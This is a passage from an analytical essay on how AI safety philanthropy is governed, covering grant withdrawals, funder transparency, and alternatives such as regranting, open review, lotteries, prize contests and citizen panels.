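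Manifund also reports SFC's policy on speech. SFC does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Advocacy of violence is fairly easy to recognise, but deciding whether work would inflame and coarsen debate requires predicting how audiences will react. People who disagree about AI will often disagree about that too. For example, some readers may find a blunt warning of extinction inflammatory, while others may think it is simply accurate.

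The policy did not exclude all campaigning. PauseAI Global won a recommendation in the round, and governance, policy and advocacy groups together received more than a quarter of the money. To judge how SFC applied the policy, outsiders would need to compare those groups with the ones it declined.

### The withdrawal of John Wentworth's grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced its 2026 recommendations on 30 September. Three days later it publicly withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. In a statement quoted by Manifund, the fund said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended amount.

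Manifund does not quote a reply from Wentworth, identify the remarks, or connect them to SFC's speech policy.

The fund said it withdrew the grant because of Wentworth's public remarks, and the quoted statement does not criticize his research. Because the fund announced its decision, others could question it, which they could not have done if the fund had quietly removed his name from the list. The fund also made a serious public accusation against him by name. Whether his remarks justified withdrawing the grant depends on what he said and in what context, but Manifund reports neither, nor whether another funder replaced the money.

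### Closing the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 because its managers wanted to do other things, not because a donor had withdrawn. When the fund began, few others made grants in AI safety. Several organisations now run large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. The fund's outgoing head, speaking for himself, thought the field needed people who could spot overlooked ideas more than it needed more time spent reading applications, and that his colleagues could do more good elsewhere.

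Another reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism's operations over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. He called the centre's caution reasonable but did not want to keep compromising.

Nobody in this account disliked the projects. A charity has to obey the law and protect its other programmes. If it hosts one of the few funds that accept applications from strangers, its caution can determine who gets a first grant, even though its lawyers never judge the research.

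The managers also chose not to pass the fund's name to new staff, because they thought its record reflected their own judgement and that donors had trusted them in particular. They kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money and gave the rest to the Transformative AI Fund, which the centre also houses and which can still support individuals. The centre is working on ways to make the difficult grants easier. Lightcone Commons imported almost all of the old fund's applications where it had permission, and it can support individuals, companies and American non-profits that lobby. Much of the work that caused friction is therefore eligible for funding elsewhere, provided it concerns AI.

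### Why small and unpopular fields are exposed

Moskovitz's point about limited attention is sound, but it works against small fields. Suppose one area receives $2 million a year and takes 20 hours of a donor's time, while another receives $200 million and takes 200 hours. The first takes ten times as much time per dollar, so a donor who is short of time will drop it even if each dollar does several times as much good there. Moskovitz said that neither insects nor digital minds needed much money.

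Another donor can also replace $2 million for a small field far more easily than $200 million for a large one. But that donor has to know the field needs money. Berger invited other funders to come forward, yet the only area he named was digital minds. A reader asked how anyone would learn that insects and wild animals needed money too.

How much notice a funder gives also matters. One commenter compared a funder's departure to a mass layoff, for which American law requires more warning because many people in the same trade start looking for work at once. When a funder that has paid for most of a small field leaves, its grantees are in the same position, since they all approach the few remaining donors together. The commenter did not think past grants oblige a donor to continue forever. A donor who no longer wants responsibility for a field can still pay for an orderly exit, which takes money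 but little further attention.

Broad exclusions also affect people who never held one of the cancelled grants. Habryka told Moskovitz that people in the field had become more cautious, and Moskovitz accepted his reading that there was "empirically a chilling effect". Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's account, so his agreement is not independent confirmation. He had not intended the effect and offered to reduce it, but he declined to explain individual decisions because he expected each new detail to give critics more to attack. Researchers outside the named areas had to guess whether their subject, their associates or something they had written might lose them a grant.

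## Arguments for and against public discussion of funding criteria

Moskovitz's preference for not explaining individual decisions is common. Most funders in this field publish at least some of their grants, but few publish their reasons, and almost none publish anything about the applicants they reject. The table, based mostly on information from Manifund, shows what seven of them had made public by 1 November 2026.

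| Funder | Grants | Reasons | Names of those who decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Most, usually within a few months | Essays on strategy, but no page for each grant since mid-2025 | Staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Every recipient and amount | None by default, though evaluators may publish their own valuations | Ten of the twelve evaluators in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | None yet | None yet | Fifteen evaluators |
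| Transformative AI Fund | None yet | Promised for a selection of grants | Head of the fund |
| Longview Philanthropy | Reports on private funds go only to donors | Same | Staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | No list for AI resilience | – | Three members of the AI resilience team |
| Manifund | All | Public comments on project pages | Donors and regrantors |

On Manifund, readers can also see the proposals nobody funds. With other funders, outsiders sometimes first learn of a grant from its recipient. Lightcone Commons had published no results by 1 November, when the forecasting company Manifold Markets announced that the round's funders were giving it $275,000.

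At a minimum, American tax law requires a private foundation to list its grants in a public yearly return, although the return may appear long after the money has moved. Tuna and Moskovitz also keep money in donor-advised funds, according to Forbes India. These are accounts at a larger charity, which reports the grants it pays but does not have to disclose whose account each one came from.

Some funders elsewhere publish much more than the minimum. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation (PHF), a British charity, puts all its grants in a searchable database to help applicants (PHF, *Transparency*). Anyone can also download its list of grants from April 2006 to December 2023.

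### From full write-ups to database entries

Open Philanthropy began with much higher ambitions for transparency. In an early interview, Candid's *GiveWell Promotes Transparency through Open Philanthropy*, a staff member complained that philanthropists made key decisions in private, so outsiders could neither learn from them nor usefully criticise them. She hoped that more philanthropists would publish their reasoning and mistakes.

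Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, explained why transparency is hard for funders. A funder that reports honestly on its results also has to report on its grantees, who may not welcome it. Staff let grantees comment on drafts, and agreeing on the wording could take months. A charity could also withdraw from GiveWell's assessment, leaving a page that said only that the charity had declined to take part. Another funder told Karnofsky that it kept its reasoning private because it would not meet academic standards.

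Karnofsky still thought the benefits were greater. Writing for the public made the staff check their thinking, and grantees often corrected them on important points. Few readers would check everything, but any of them could trace a surprising claim back to the evidence.

Two years later he had changed his mind about how much to publish. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He preferred the word "openness" to "transparency", which he thought implied that a funder would explain everything. GiveWell needed to explain itself fully because it was asking the public to follow its recommendations, whereas Open Philanthropy mainly had to give money away well and could share its general thinking without defending each decision.

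He gave three reasons for the change:

- The grants had become harder to explain. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding took more than 70 hours of his own time, and they gave only an outline of the argument.
- Some subjects were now controversial. Detailed write-ups could help a grantee's opponents, attract harassment or damage Open Philanthropy's reputation.
- Programme officers no longer wrote one document for both colleagues and the public. This saved them time, but other staff now had to produce the public version separately.

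Karnofsky also reported that the general public offered few helpful criticisms, so Open Philanthropy relied on specialists. But he acknowledged that readers saw only part of the argument. A funder that explains less should expect less useful criticism, so the poor response was partly a result of Open Philanthropy's incomplete explanations.

Open Philanthropy had made exceptions even before 2016. Its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* explains that staff wanted to be able to say little about a sensitive grant without making it look extremely unusual. A missing write-up would attract attention if only sensitive grants lacked one.

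Later changes reduced the published detail further. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from old pages, according to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*. In mid-2025 it stopped producing a page with a brief summary for most grants. Coefficient Giving now promises database entries for the "vast majority" of grants in *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, but it tells grantees in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that by default it publishes basic information about all grants, with a broad account of its reasons. Because these descriptions differ, even a grantee might be unsure how much the public will learn.

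The Long-Term Future Fund's managers also explained their awards one by one in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). They supported Ought, an AI research group, partly because Ought got almost all its money from two sources and wanted more sources. When the fund later introduced a database, a manager called the old reports excellent but said they took too much time away from evaluating applications.

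### The case for scrutiny

Outsiders can catch mistakes that a small staff misses. *Some feedback please, esp. if it's about the content, ToC, methods, etc* argues for public comments on proposals, partly because a grantmaker has read at least some of the project and taken it seriously. Many of these projects try to work out what other people should do, so a grantmaker's objections could improve the work. The applicant could also correct the grantmaker.

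One public exchange in late 2024 uncovered a funding criterion. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote a post to correct misconceptions about the team's grants, including the idea that it avoided conservatives. The staff member said the team regularly recommended right-of-centre policy work to several funders. A reader asked whether the post's omission of Good Ventures meant anything. The staff member confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some of this work.

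A funder could instead consult experts in private. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, by a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, describes an applicant who claimed to have a new line of research. The manager learned from a scientist in a neighbouring field, without any publicity, that it was a common one. But the funder chooses which experts to ask and which doubts to raise with them. The same manager once had concerns about an applicant's history that later seemed unfounded, after another funder had already supported the person. The applicant could have answered those concerns only if they knew about them.

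In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich treats large-scale philanthropy as a form of power, and points out that a foundation has neither customers who can stop buying nor voters who can remove it. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can damage equality between citizens even when it does good, because donors gain influence over public matters that other people lack and may override the judgement of those they help. Everyone has a stake in whether humanity survives, so both arguments apply strongly when a few donors decide which dangers get studied.

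Reich also offers the best reply, which is that foundations can be valuable to a democracy because they can run long, risky experiments that companies and elected governments avoid. The public can then adopt the ones that work. Research on unlikely catastrophes decades away is a good example. But this defence gives funders a reason to publish what they tried and learned, since society can't adopt or reject an experiment it knows nothing about. Reich also considers the defence that many donors with different ideas make society more pluralistic, but this defence is much weaker when one funder provides most of a field's money.

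Saunders-Hastings's objection is harder to meet with disclosure. A donor who explains every decision still makes all of them.

Applicants have a more practical reason to want criteria published. *Open philanthropy*, by the British charity think tank NPC, argues that secrecy leaves charities guessing what funders want. If 100 people each spend ten hours on proposals that a donor has already ruled out, they waste 1,000 hours that a short public statement could have saved. The Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that most guesses about why it had refused something were wrong, which is a good argument for publishing more.

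Criteria also affect people who never apply. A reader in the same exchange argued that a dominant funder should be especially open about subjects it will not support. Someone who cared about such a subject might then take a well-paid job and donate to it instead of working on it. The staff member answered that Good Ventures' limits were fuzzy and might change, and that they should not affect many plans because other donors had millions of dollars available for conservative AI policy work. By this account, what was scarce was good proposals. If so, people who wrongly assumed there was no money needed the information even more.

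Reich and others also argue that donors owe the public an account because their giving reduces their taxes. If a donor's tax rate is 35 per cent, a fully deductible gift of $1 million costs the donor $650,000 and the government $350,000 in lost tax revenue, but the donor alone chooses the recipient.

The tax-subsidy argument supports less disclosure than it seems to. Churches and universities benefit from the same tax rules without explaining every decision, and very large donors often give more than they can deduct. Some tax theorists think income a person gives away should not count as their taxable income, in which case the deduction is not a subsidy. The public has a good claim to know where tax-favoured money went and whether it served a charitable purpose, but a weaker claim to know a grantmaker's private opinion of each applicant.

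Governments also use work that these donors fund. Coefficient Giving supported Cybench, which tests AI models' hacking abilities, and LAB-Bench, which helps testers assess biological risks. Coefficient Giving says national AI safety institutes have adopted benchmarks of this kind. Officials can check a technical test, whoever paid for it, but advice that rests on judgement about which dangers matter is harder to check. The people receiving such advice should therefore know who funded it, though they don't need to see the grantmaker's notes.

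### The case against

Donors can answer that the money is theirs. Nobody had a right to the grants that Good Ventures stopped making, and most billionaires give nothing to these causes. After the 2024 exits, one forum reader remarked that all the other 8.1 billion people in the world gave less than Moskovitz to the reader's favourite causes, and found it funny that he and his advisers attracted the most complaints from effective altruists.

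Ownership gives a donor the right to choose, but other people can still question the choice. Moskovitz could keep all his criteria even if they were published. His claim is also weaker for money already in the foundation than for his personal fortune, because American law requires a private foundation to use its assets for charitable purposes. He and Tuna may still direct how the foundation uses the money, but they can't take it back for themselves.

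Publishing assessments can hurt applicants. The manager's post, *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, describes refusals that followed evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. Some of the information came from people who had spoken in confidence. Good applicants might stay away if they risked having such things published. Other funders might also treat a published refusal as final, although the manager calls the fund's choices highly subjective. A list of refusals without reasons could do more damage than a full explanation, because other funders couldn't judge whether the refusals were fair.

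If the fund kept publishing under these conditions, its write-ups would probably become bland. Karnofsky's staff were already reluctant to publish anything that made a grantee very uncomfortable, and negotiated the wording line by line. But a funder can describe its standards without naming anyone, as the Long-Term Future Fund did by using fictional grants in *The grant decision boundary*.

Applicants may also learn to satisfy published criteria without doing better work. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong. Without being asked, 16 of the strong ones and 16 of the 80 weak ones include a detailed theory of change. If the funder considers only those 32, half of its candidates are strong. If it announces the rule, all 100 applicants include one, and only a fifth of its candidates are strong.

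But if the funder tells only its friends its criteria, all of its friends will pass, whether they are strong or weak applicants, while most strangers will not. Insiders can already exploit unwritten rules. For example, one S-process evaluator advised applicants to ask for more money. The danger of applicants gaming the criteria also depends on what the funder publishes. A rule about the form of an application is easy to satisfy, but if a fund supports only AI safety, applicants can meet that condition only by proposing work on AI safety.

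Some work is dangerous to describe. Describing a grant to investigate a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, for example, could alert an attacker to the weakness. Open Philanthropy also cited grantees in countries whose governments have targeted charity workers, and groups whose opponents could prepare for their political campaigns. Even a bare list of grants can create such risks. *SFF is very suboptimal* criticises the Survival and Flourishing Fund partly because its process leaves no room for private work.

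These are good reasons to withhold or delay particular grants, and Coefficient says such cases are rare. But it had already announced the largest of the missing grants elsewhere, so secrecy can't explain why those were missing from its database. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others were left out to protect someone and how many because of poor record-keeping. A funder could publish the number and total value of withheld grants without identifying them, though a very small total might still reveal something about them.

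Explanations also take staff time. Coefficient's two catastrophic-risk lists had 232 grants for 2025. If a public explanation of each took ten hours, the total would be 2,320 hours, or a year's work for about 1.3 full-time employees. At 70 hours each, as much as Karnofsky spent on his two posts, the work would require nine employees. Coefficient has 119 people working on grants across all its causes, so it seems able to spare 1.3 employees but not nine. Both estimates leave out the time grantees would spend on drafts. Describing a fund's general criteria would take much less time, because the staff could do it once and then update it.

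Smaller funders have less capacity to give feedback. One Long-Term Future Fund manager said the fund should give applicants more feedback if it had about three times as many grantmakers, but that until then, faster decisions and more public communication were higher priorities.

The last worry is that public pressure would push funders towards safe and popular projects. GiveWell looks for charities it can justify with public evidence, and Open Philanthropy could consider riskier ideas because it dropped that requirement. Reich's defence of foundations as experimenters also depends on some freedom from public opinion. Good Ventures refused to fund work on digital minds partly because of how people might see it, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

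This pressure remains when funding decisions are secret. A donor who worries about embarrassment can quietly drop an unpopular subject before anyone has a chance to defend it. Moskovitz explained many of his reasons only because people questioned him on a public forum, and he later reopened some of the excluded areas. The questions may not have changed his mind, but they gave other donors some idea of what to fund instead.

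### Hostile scrutiny

Journalists and political opponents have used information about past grants to attack Coefficient. In February 2026 Fox News reported that Open Philanthropy had given about $130 million to criminal justice reform, mostly to progressive groups, before handing that work to a separate organisation in 2021. One critic said Open Philanthropy "quietly funds all kinds of radical projects", but the precise amounts probably came from grants it had published itself.

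The facts were useful, but Fox News presented them misleadingly. The recipients for which it reported grant amounts received about $25 million, a fifth of the total. One of them, a group whose director wants to abolish the American immigration enforcement agency, received $24,000, less than 0.02 per cent of the total. Fox also quoted a statement that another group made in January 2026. Open Philanthropy had stopped making these grants more than four years earlier, and a grant in 2018 doesn't show that it supports what the recipient says in 2026.

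A Coefficient spokesperson replied that the programme had aimed to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together. It had also funded the American Conservative Union's criminal justice centre, and in that period President Trump had signed the First Step Act, a bipartisan reform law. The article included this reply and put the grants to the union at $612,000. Both the attack and part of the defence therefore drew on the same public record.

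In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. It later reported that RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funds, had played a large part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics feared that the money was drawing attention towards distant catastrophes and rules that would suit the leading AI companies.

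In late 2024, the same member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team responded to such criticism by saying that its AI teams spent almost no time promoting specific policies themselves and that its grantees often disagreed with one another. Some grantees, the team member added, recommended rules that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed. This reasonably answers the charge that Open Philanthropy dictated a policy or served the companies. But a funder can shape a debate by choosing who takes part, even if the participants disagree. Disclosure was valuable here because voters have good reason to know who pays people working in their representatives' offices.

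The attacks became more frequent in the autumn of 2026. In September the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). In October The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI development in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Its evidence consists largely of shared funders, former jobs and political donations. Two non-profits had helped organise an open letter signed by 1,300 AI company employees. One of them, Encode AI, had disclosed money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

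These connections don't show that a donor planned the letter. The Stanford Review notes that a leader of the other non-profit, Guidelight, used to work at Longview, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But that person joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed. The newspaper also treats Tallinn as the sole founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had several founders. Readers can find such mistakes because so much of the record is public.

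Grant records can also support fairer criticism, such as Stan's article on Redwood Research's reliance on Coefficient. Hiding the records would have hindered her as much as the newspaper that alleged a conspiracy.

Hostile scrutiny shows both the value and the drawbacks of disclosure. Such attacks can embarrass funders, and fear of them contributed to Good Ventures' narrower giving. But Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna couldn't have avoided the attacks just by publishing less, since tax returns, former employees and recipients' announcements would still have revealed many of the connections. Explaining the purpose of a grant may not help much either, since Moskovitz's public correction about Chesa Boudin persuaded few of the people who blamed him.

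Some in the field are preparing for more attention rather than trying to avoid it. Transformer reported that in February 2026 a Coefficient grantmaker urged organisations to expect it if they received large gifts from Anthropic's staff, and to invest in "high-integrity conduct" beforehand.

### How far each argument reaches

Each argument bears differently on the four degrees of scrutiny. In the table, "for" means the argument supports the practice, "against" means it weighs against the practice, and a dash means it has little bearing either way.

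| Argument | Publishing grant lists | Publishing reasons | Debating criteria in public | Giving outsiders a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders catch errors | For | For | For | Weakly for |
| Power needs justification | For | For | For | For |
| Applicants need to know the criteria | Weakly for | For | For | – |
| Taxpayers share the cost | For | Weakly for | Weakly for | – |
| Governments use the work | For | Weakly for | Weakly for | – |
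| Donors own the money | – | – | – | Against |
| Candid assessments harm applicants | – | Against, for individuals | – | Against, if outsiders see the files |
| Applicants game the criteria | – | Against, for detailed scoring rules | Weakly against | – |
| Some work is hazardous to describe | Against, in rare cases | Against, in rare cases | – | Against, in rare cases |
| Explanation takes staff time | – | Against, for every grant | Weakly against | Against |
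| Pressure favours popular projects | Weakly against | Weakly against | Weakly against | Against |

Only the argument about power clearly supports giving outsiders a say, and it faces several objections. Someone who thinks donors are entitled to make the final decision can still think they should publish their criteria and answer questions about them. The case for this openness is stronger for Coefficient than for a fund with 1 per cent of the money, because applicants have fewer other funders to turn to if Coefficient makes a mistake.

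The objections to publishing reasons mostly concern individuals. "We doubt that this applicant can do the work" may be unfair to publish and impossible for the applicant to answer without revealing private information. "We don't fund research on insects" reveals much less and is more useful to other donors. In a very small field, even a general statement can identify a particular grantee, so the funder should warn that grantee first. Good Ventures notified its affected grantees in 2024, and it could then have published the list of subjects it was leaving without giving its opinion of anyone's work.

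## Other ways of dividing the money, and how they have performed

Besides explaining their decisions, funders can change who makes them or how. Several smaller funders have tried this, some for long enough to have results.

### Regranting

Manifund, like the FTX Future Fund before it, gives regrantors their own budgets, and it has done so for AI safety every year since 2023. The budgets range from $50,000 to $400,000, according to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, and regrantors do not have to persuade a committee.

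Manifund thinks larger funders are too slow and that committees discourage speculative grants. When it announced its 2025 regrantors, Manifund said money could reach a grantee's bank account within a week of a recommendation. It prefers regrantors who can spend at least five hours a month on the role, and it encourages them to find small, early projects through their own contacts. Large donors pay an extra 5 per cent towards Manifund's costs.

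Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The average grant is about $15,000, compared with about $185,000 for the FTX Future Fund's regrants. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, half of the 146 grants were for less than about $7,000. One regrantor gave $600 so that someone could present a poster in Tokyo. A foundation that investigates each grant for months could not sensibly make grants this small.

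A few projects still received much of the money. Five regrantors gave Forethought $365,000, 18 per cent of the cycle's total, after one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, asked it to apply. MacAskill works at Forethought and it already had money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it was not an overlooked newcomer. The $135,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure fits the programme's purpose better. Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting Lightcone, and two of its four backers mentioned that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders.

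In its appeal for the 2026 programme, Manifund cites several early successes:

- Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, received its first $143,000 in 2023. It later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant.
- Rob Long received $7,200, which let him spend five weeks on AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. He went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.
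- ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, received about $38,000 when its whole budget was $35,000 a year. It now has five full-time staff.
- Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users, received $335,000, although it already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Manifund makes its strongest claim about Timaeus. It treats the $143,000 in funding as a stake in a start-up and calculates that it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the programme's entire budget to date. The regrantors spotted a group that Coefficient, the field's largest funder, later wanted to support. But a later grant is not evidence that the research made AI safer, and counting such grants as success gives regrantors a reason to guess what Coefficient will like. Richardson also thinks Timaeus would probably have found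 other money, in which case the regrants mainly helped it start several months sooner.

Manifund was raising money when it chose these examples. It had an AI model rank its past grants, and six of the model's top eight went on the list. Richardson does report a weaker result, Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research, which attracted about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition and whose planned version for policymakers never appeared. Nobody has compared all 331 grants with what a conventional funder achieved with a similar sum.

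Regrantors' private knowledge makes them useful, but it also leads them to fund people they know. Evan Hubinger had mentored a founder of Timaeus before he helped fund it, and Manifund would rather he fund his own trainees than the programme that trains them. Many of the 2025 regrantors had themselves received Manifund grants, including Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn. Regrantors also influence one another, and *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor* describes others endorsing or deferring to its author's reasoning on several projects. One of those projects was by Holly Elmore. Coefficient, the largest funder, has turned down her campaign group, so regrantors do sometimes support people whom it won't.

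The programme, too, has ties to AI companies. Nanda directed about $450,000 in the latest cycle, more than a fifth of the total. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI laboratories, and it now wants such people to fund part of their own budgets.

### Public applications and open review

One grant on Manifund's public platform can attract others. Leech's survey received $9,000 from two regrantors. Open Philanthropy then gave $5,000, after a staff member learned of the survey from a Manifund post. Other donors added $12,000.

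The grantmaking.ai round in mid-2026 was a larger test of public applications. Anton Makiievskyi paid for the $1 million round, and Manifund distributed the money. The launch plan, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, prioritised speed because large funders take months. Applicants could request $5,000 to $50,000 and didn't need a legal entity. Most of each application was public, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

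The round screened out 143 of its 581 applications, and its 33 grants averaged $30,303. Another 58 applications were endorsed but not funded, which suggests that money was scarcer than good proposals. Before the deadline, a member of the team had told a prospective applicant that the opposite seemed true.

The round was more open to new applicants than to new judges. Manifund names three reviewers, Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, all of whom were also Manifund regrantors. They could see one another's private reviews, although the organisers had considered hiding them. A proposal that these three disliked therefore had little chance, no matter how many people could read it.

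In a retrospective published on 14 August, the organisers said they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans. By November they had not announced a second round. Grantees have to post quarterly updates, which may eventually show what they achieved, but unfunded applicants do not. Without information about both groups, nobody can tell how well the reviewers chose.

Open calls also take a lot of applicants' time. The round received about 18 applications for each grant. If each application took five hours to write, applicants spent 88 hours for every $30,303 awarded. Lightcone Commons reduces this work by importing applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund.

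ACX Grants, the blog Astral Codex Ten's programme for projects in many subjects, had similar odds in 2025, with 42 grants for 654 applications. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that some good ideas were turned down because evaluators couldn't study them closely enough, had complicated conflicts of interest or ran out of money. Even this short explanation shows applicants that a refusal doesn't necessarily mean their idea was bad.

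The blog also publishes grantees' accounts of their progress, but *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* lacks replies from many of them. Missing replies can make a programme look better than it is. If half the projects succeed, and 80 per cent of successful grantees reply but only 40 per cent of the others do, two-thirds of the replies will describe successes.

Even finished work is hard to value. In *Austin's Scores*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, describes judging a set of forecasting projects, a narrow field he knew something about. He could imagine changing any of his valuations by a factor of two, and he felt too influenced by how much money and time people had spent.

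### Lotteries among good proposals

The Swiss National Science Foundation, a large public funder, draws lots when its panels cannot separate proposals near the funding line. It first tried this with postdoctoral fellowships and extended it to all its schemes in 2021. The foundation's statisticians have proposed a method for deciding which proposals should enter the draw:

1. A model estimates each proposal's rank from its scores, allowing for harsh and lenient reviewers.
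2. The model also gives a range of plausible ranks for each proposal.
3. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is above the line and rejects those whose whole range is below it.
4. It draws lots among the rest.

The British Academy went further in 2022 with its small research grants, worth up to £10,000. Assessors decide only whether a proposal is good enough, and every proposal that passes enters the draw. The academy has reported more applications, and winners from a wider range of ethnic backgrounds and universities. Some of that change may be due to different people applying rather than to the draw. Neither funder has shown that its lottery led to better research.

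A small field could award small grants by lottery. If the grantmaking.ai reviewers had been sure about 15 of the 91 proposals they endorsed, they could have funded those 15 and drawn the other 18 grants from the remaining 76, giving each a 24 per cent chance. Losing applicants would at least know that they had qualified, and a funder could not hold an applicant's opinions against them once their proposal had entered the draw.

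Reviewers can still favour people like themselves when they decide which proposals qualify for the draw. If they endorsed 60 proposals that shared their outlook and 31 equally good ones that did not, a draw for 33 grants would on average pick about 22 from the first group and 11 from the second.

Lotteries are also a poor fit for some decisions. A funder should not leave a potentially dangerous project to chance, and a donor deciding whether to spend $160 million on one new institute has no group of similar proposals to draw from. Travel grants and a few months' salary for people changing careers are better suited to a lottery.

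### Paying for criticism

In 2022, organisers from the effective altruism movement ran a contest for criticism of its ideas and institutions. The prize money came through the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme. The contest received 341 entries, 31 of which won prizes totalling about $120,000. The top prizes went to work on GiveWell's method of comparing charities and to a review of an influential forecast of AI progress. Nuño Sempere won a smaller prize for criticising Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice. No funder is known to have changed an existential-risk grant because of the contest.

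GiveWell changed its estimates after the Happier Lives Institute, a research group led by Michael Plant, showed that GiveWell had assumed the income gains from treating children for worms would not fade over time. GiveWell accepted the point, paid the institute $20,000, and estimated that it would have directed $2 million to $8 million less to deworming had it accounted for this earlier. The critics could find the mistake because GiveWell publishes its calculations. Existential-risk funders publish few calculations of this kind, so critics competing for a prize for finding errors in their grants would have little to check.

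Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in 2023 for essays on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. One of the two first-prize essays argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. The other disputed an argument that AI systems would suddenly become much more dangerous. A funder can therefore reward people who question its assumptions, though this contest isn't known to have changed Open Philanthropy's grants.

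Contests usually pay writers only after they have done the work, so they do little to support critics without a salary. The organiser also chooses the judges.

### Elected and outside panels

In the forum post about her paper with Kemp, Cremer called for breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers, paying for critical work and giving people lower down the movement some control over money. *Doing EA Better* proposed a trial in which rotating or randomly chosen panels, advised by experts, would divide small sums, to compare the panels' choices with an ordinary committee's. It also called for the movement to make its funding decisions collectively within five years. No large existential-risk funder is known to have run the trial.

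Users of the Effective Altruism Forum have voted on how to divide a shared donation fund since 2023. The fund has been small, and the voters mostly belong to the movement whose narrowness Cremer criticised. Such elections also raise the question of who may vote, since a group could recruit voters to win money.

*The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a reply to the reformers, states the donors' objection in its title. If the movement tried to take control of Moskovitz's giving, he could stop giving.

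However, a donor can agree to give up control. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents, selected to reflect the country's population, give away €25 million of her fortune. They met over six weekends, heard from experts and chose 77 organisations. At €1,200 per person per weekend, their fees would have totalled at most €360,000, or about €4,700 per organisation, excluding staff and venues.

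Those residents mostly considered familiar social causes. They would have found it much harder to judge which of two laboratories had the better plan for making AI models interpretable. But experts have no special authority on how to weigh people alive now against future generations, or how much risk to accept for faster technological progress. A citizens' panel could divide a budget between broad causes and let specialists choose the projects. Members might still neglect a subject such as digital minds because it seems strange.

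### Government-backed funds and other foundations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, decides which research its Alignment Project funds but doesn't provide all the money. OpenAI is providing about 22 per cent, based on the total in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The project gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million in fields that include economics, game theory and cryptography, so it can reach academics who have never worked on AI safety.

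According to Manifund, the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The project therefore depends partly on AI companies and the field's existing donors for its money. The choice of grants may be more independent of them, since the institute uses its own selection process and OpenAI says its contribution does not influence that process. Manifund found no published figures for each backer's contribution, so outsiders cannot tell how much money would remain if all the companies withdrew.

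AI companies have more direct control over the AI Safety Fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up in 2023 with more than $10 million. An outside institute managed the fund at first, but the forum took over in 2025 when the institute was closing. The fund now seems to be winding down.

Older foundations are also entering the field. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) promised $100 million over five years for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, including protecting infrastructure and writing international rules. Even if all of it went to AI safety, $20 million a year would be about 1 per cent of the giving Manifund expects in 2026. Humanity AI (2026) is offering $10 million for American community projects on AI in education, work and the arts. This may suit people whom existential-risk funders reject for studying present harms, but it won't replace funding for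 research on extinction.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money invested in AI. If so, a crash in AI shares could shrink the budgets of the older donors as well as the newer ones. Government funds would be less directly exposed, though ministers can cut them for other reasons.

### How the arrangements compare

Established funders vary greatly in speed. BlueDot's rapid grants take five days on average, while the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in the period covered by Bergal (2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the results of its 2026 main round 161 days after the deadline. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls in May and had announced no winners more than five months later. Some of these funders make much larger grants than others, so the slower ones are not necessarily less efficient.

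There is even less information about how much time each method takes. If Manifund's 13 regrantors each worked the suggested minimum of five hours a month over the latest cycle, they spent about seven hours per grant. The table uses that estimate and shows a dash where no figure is available.

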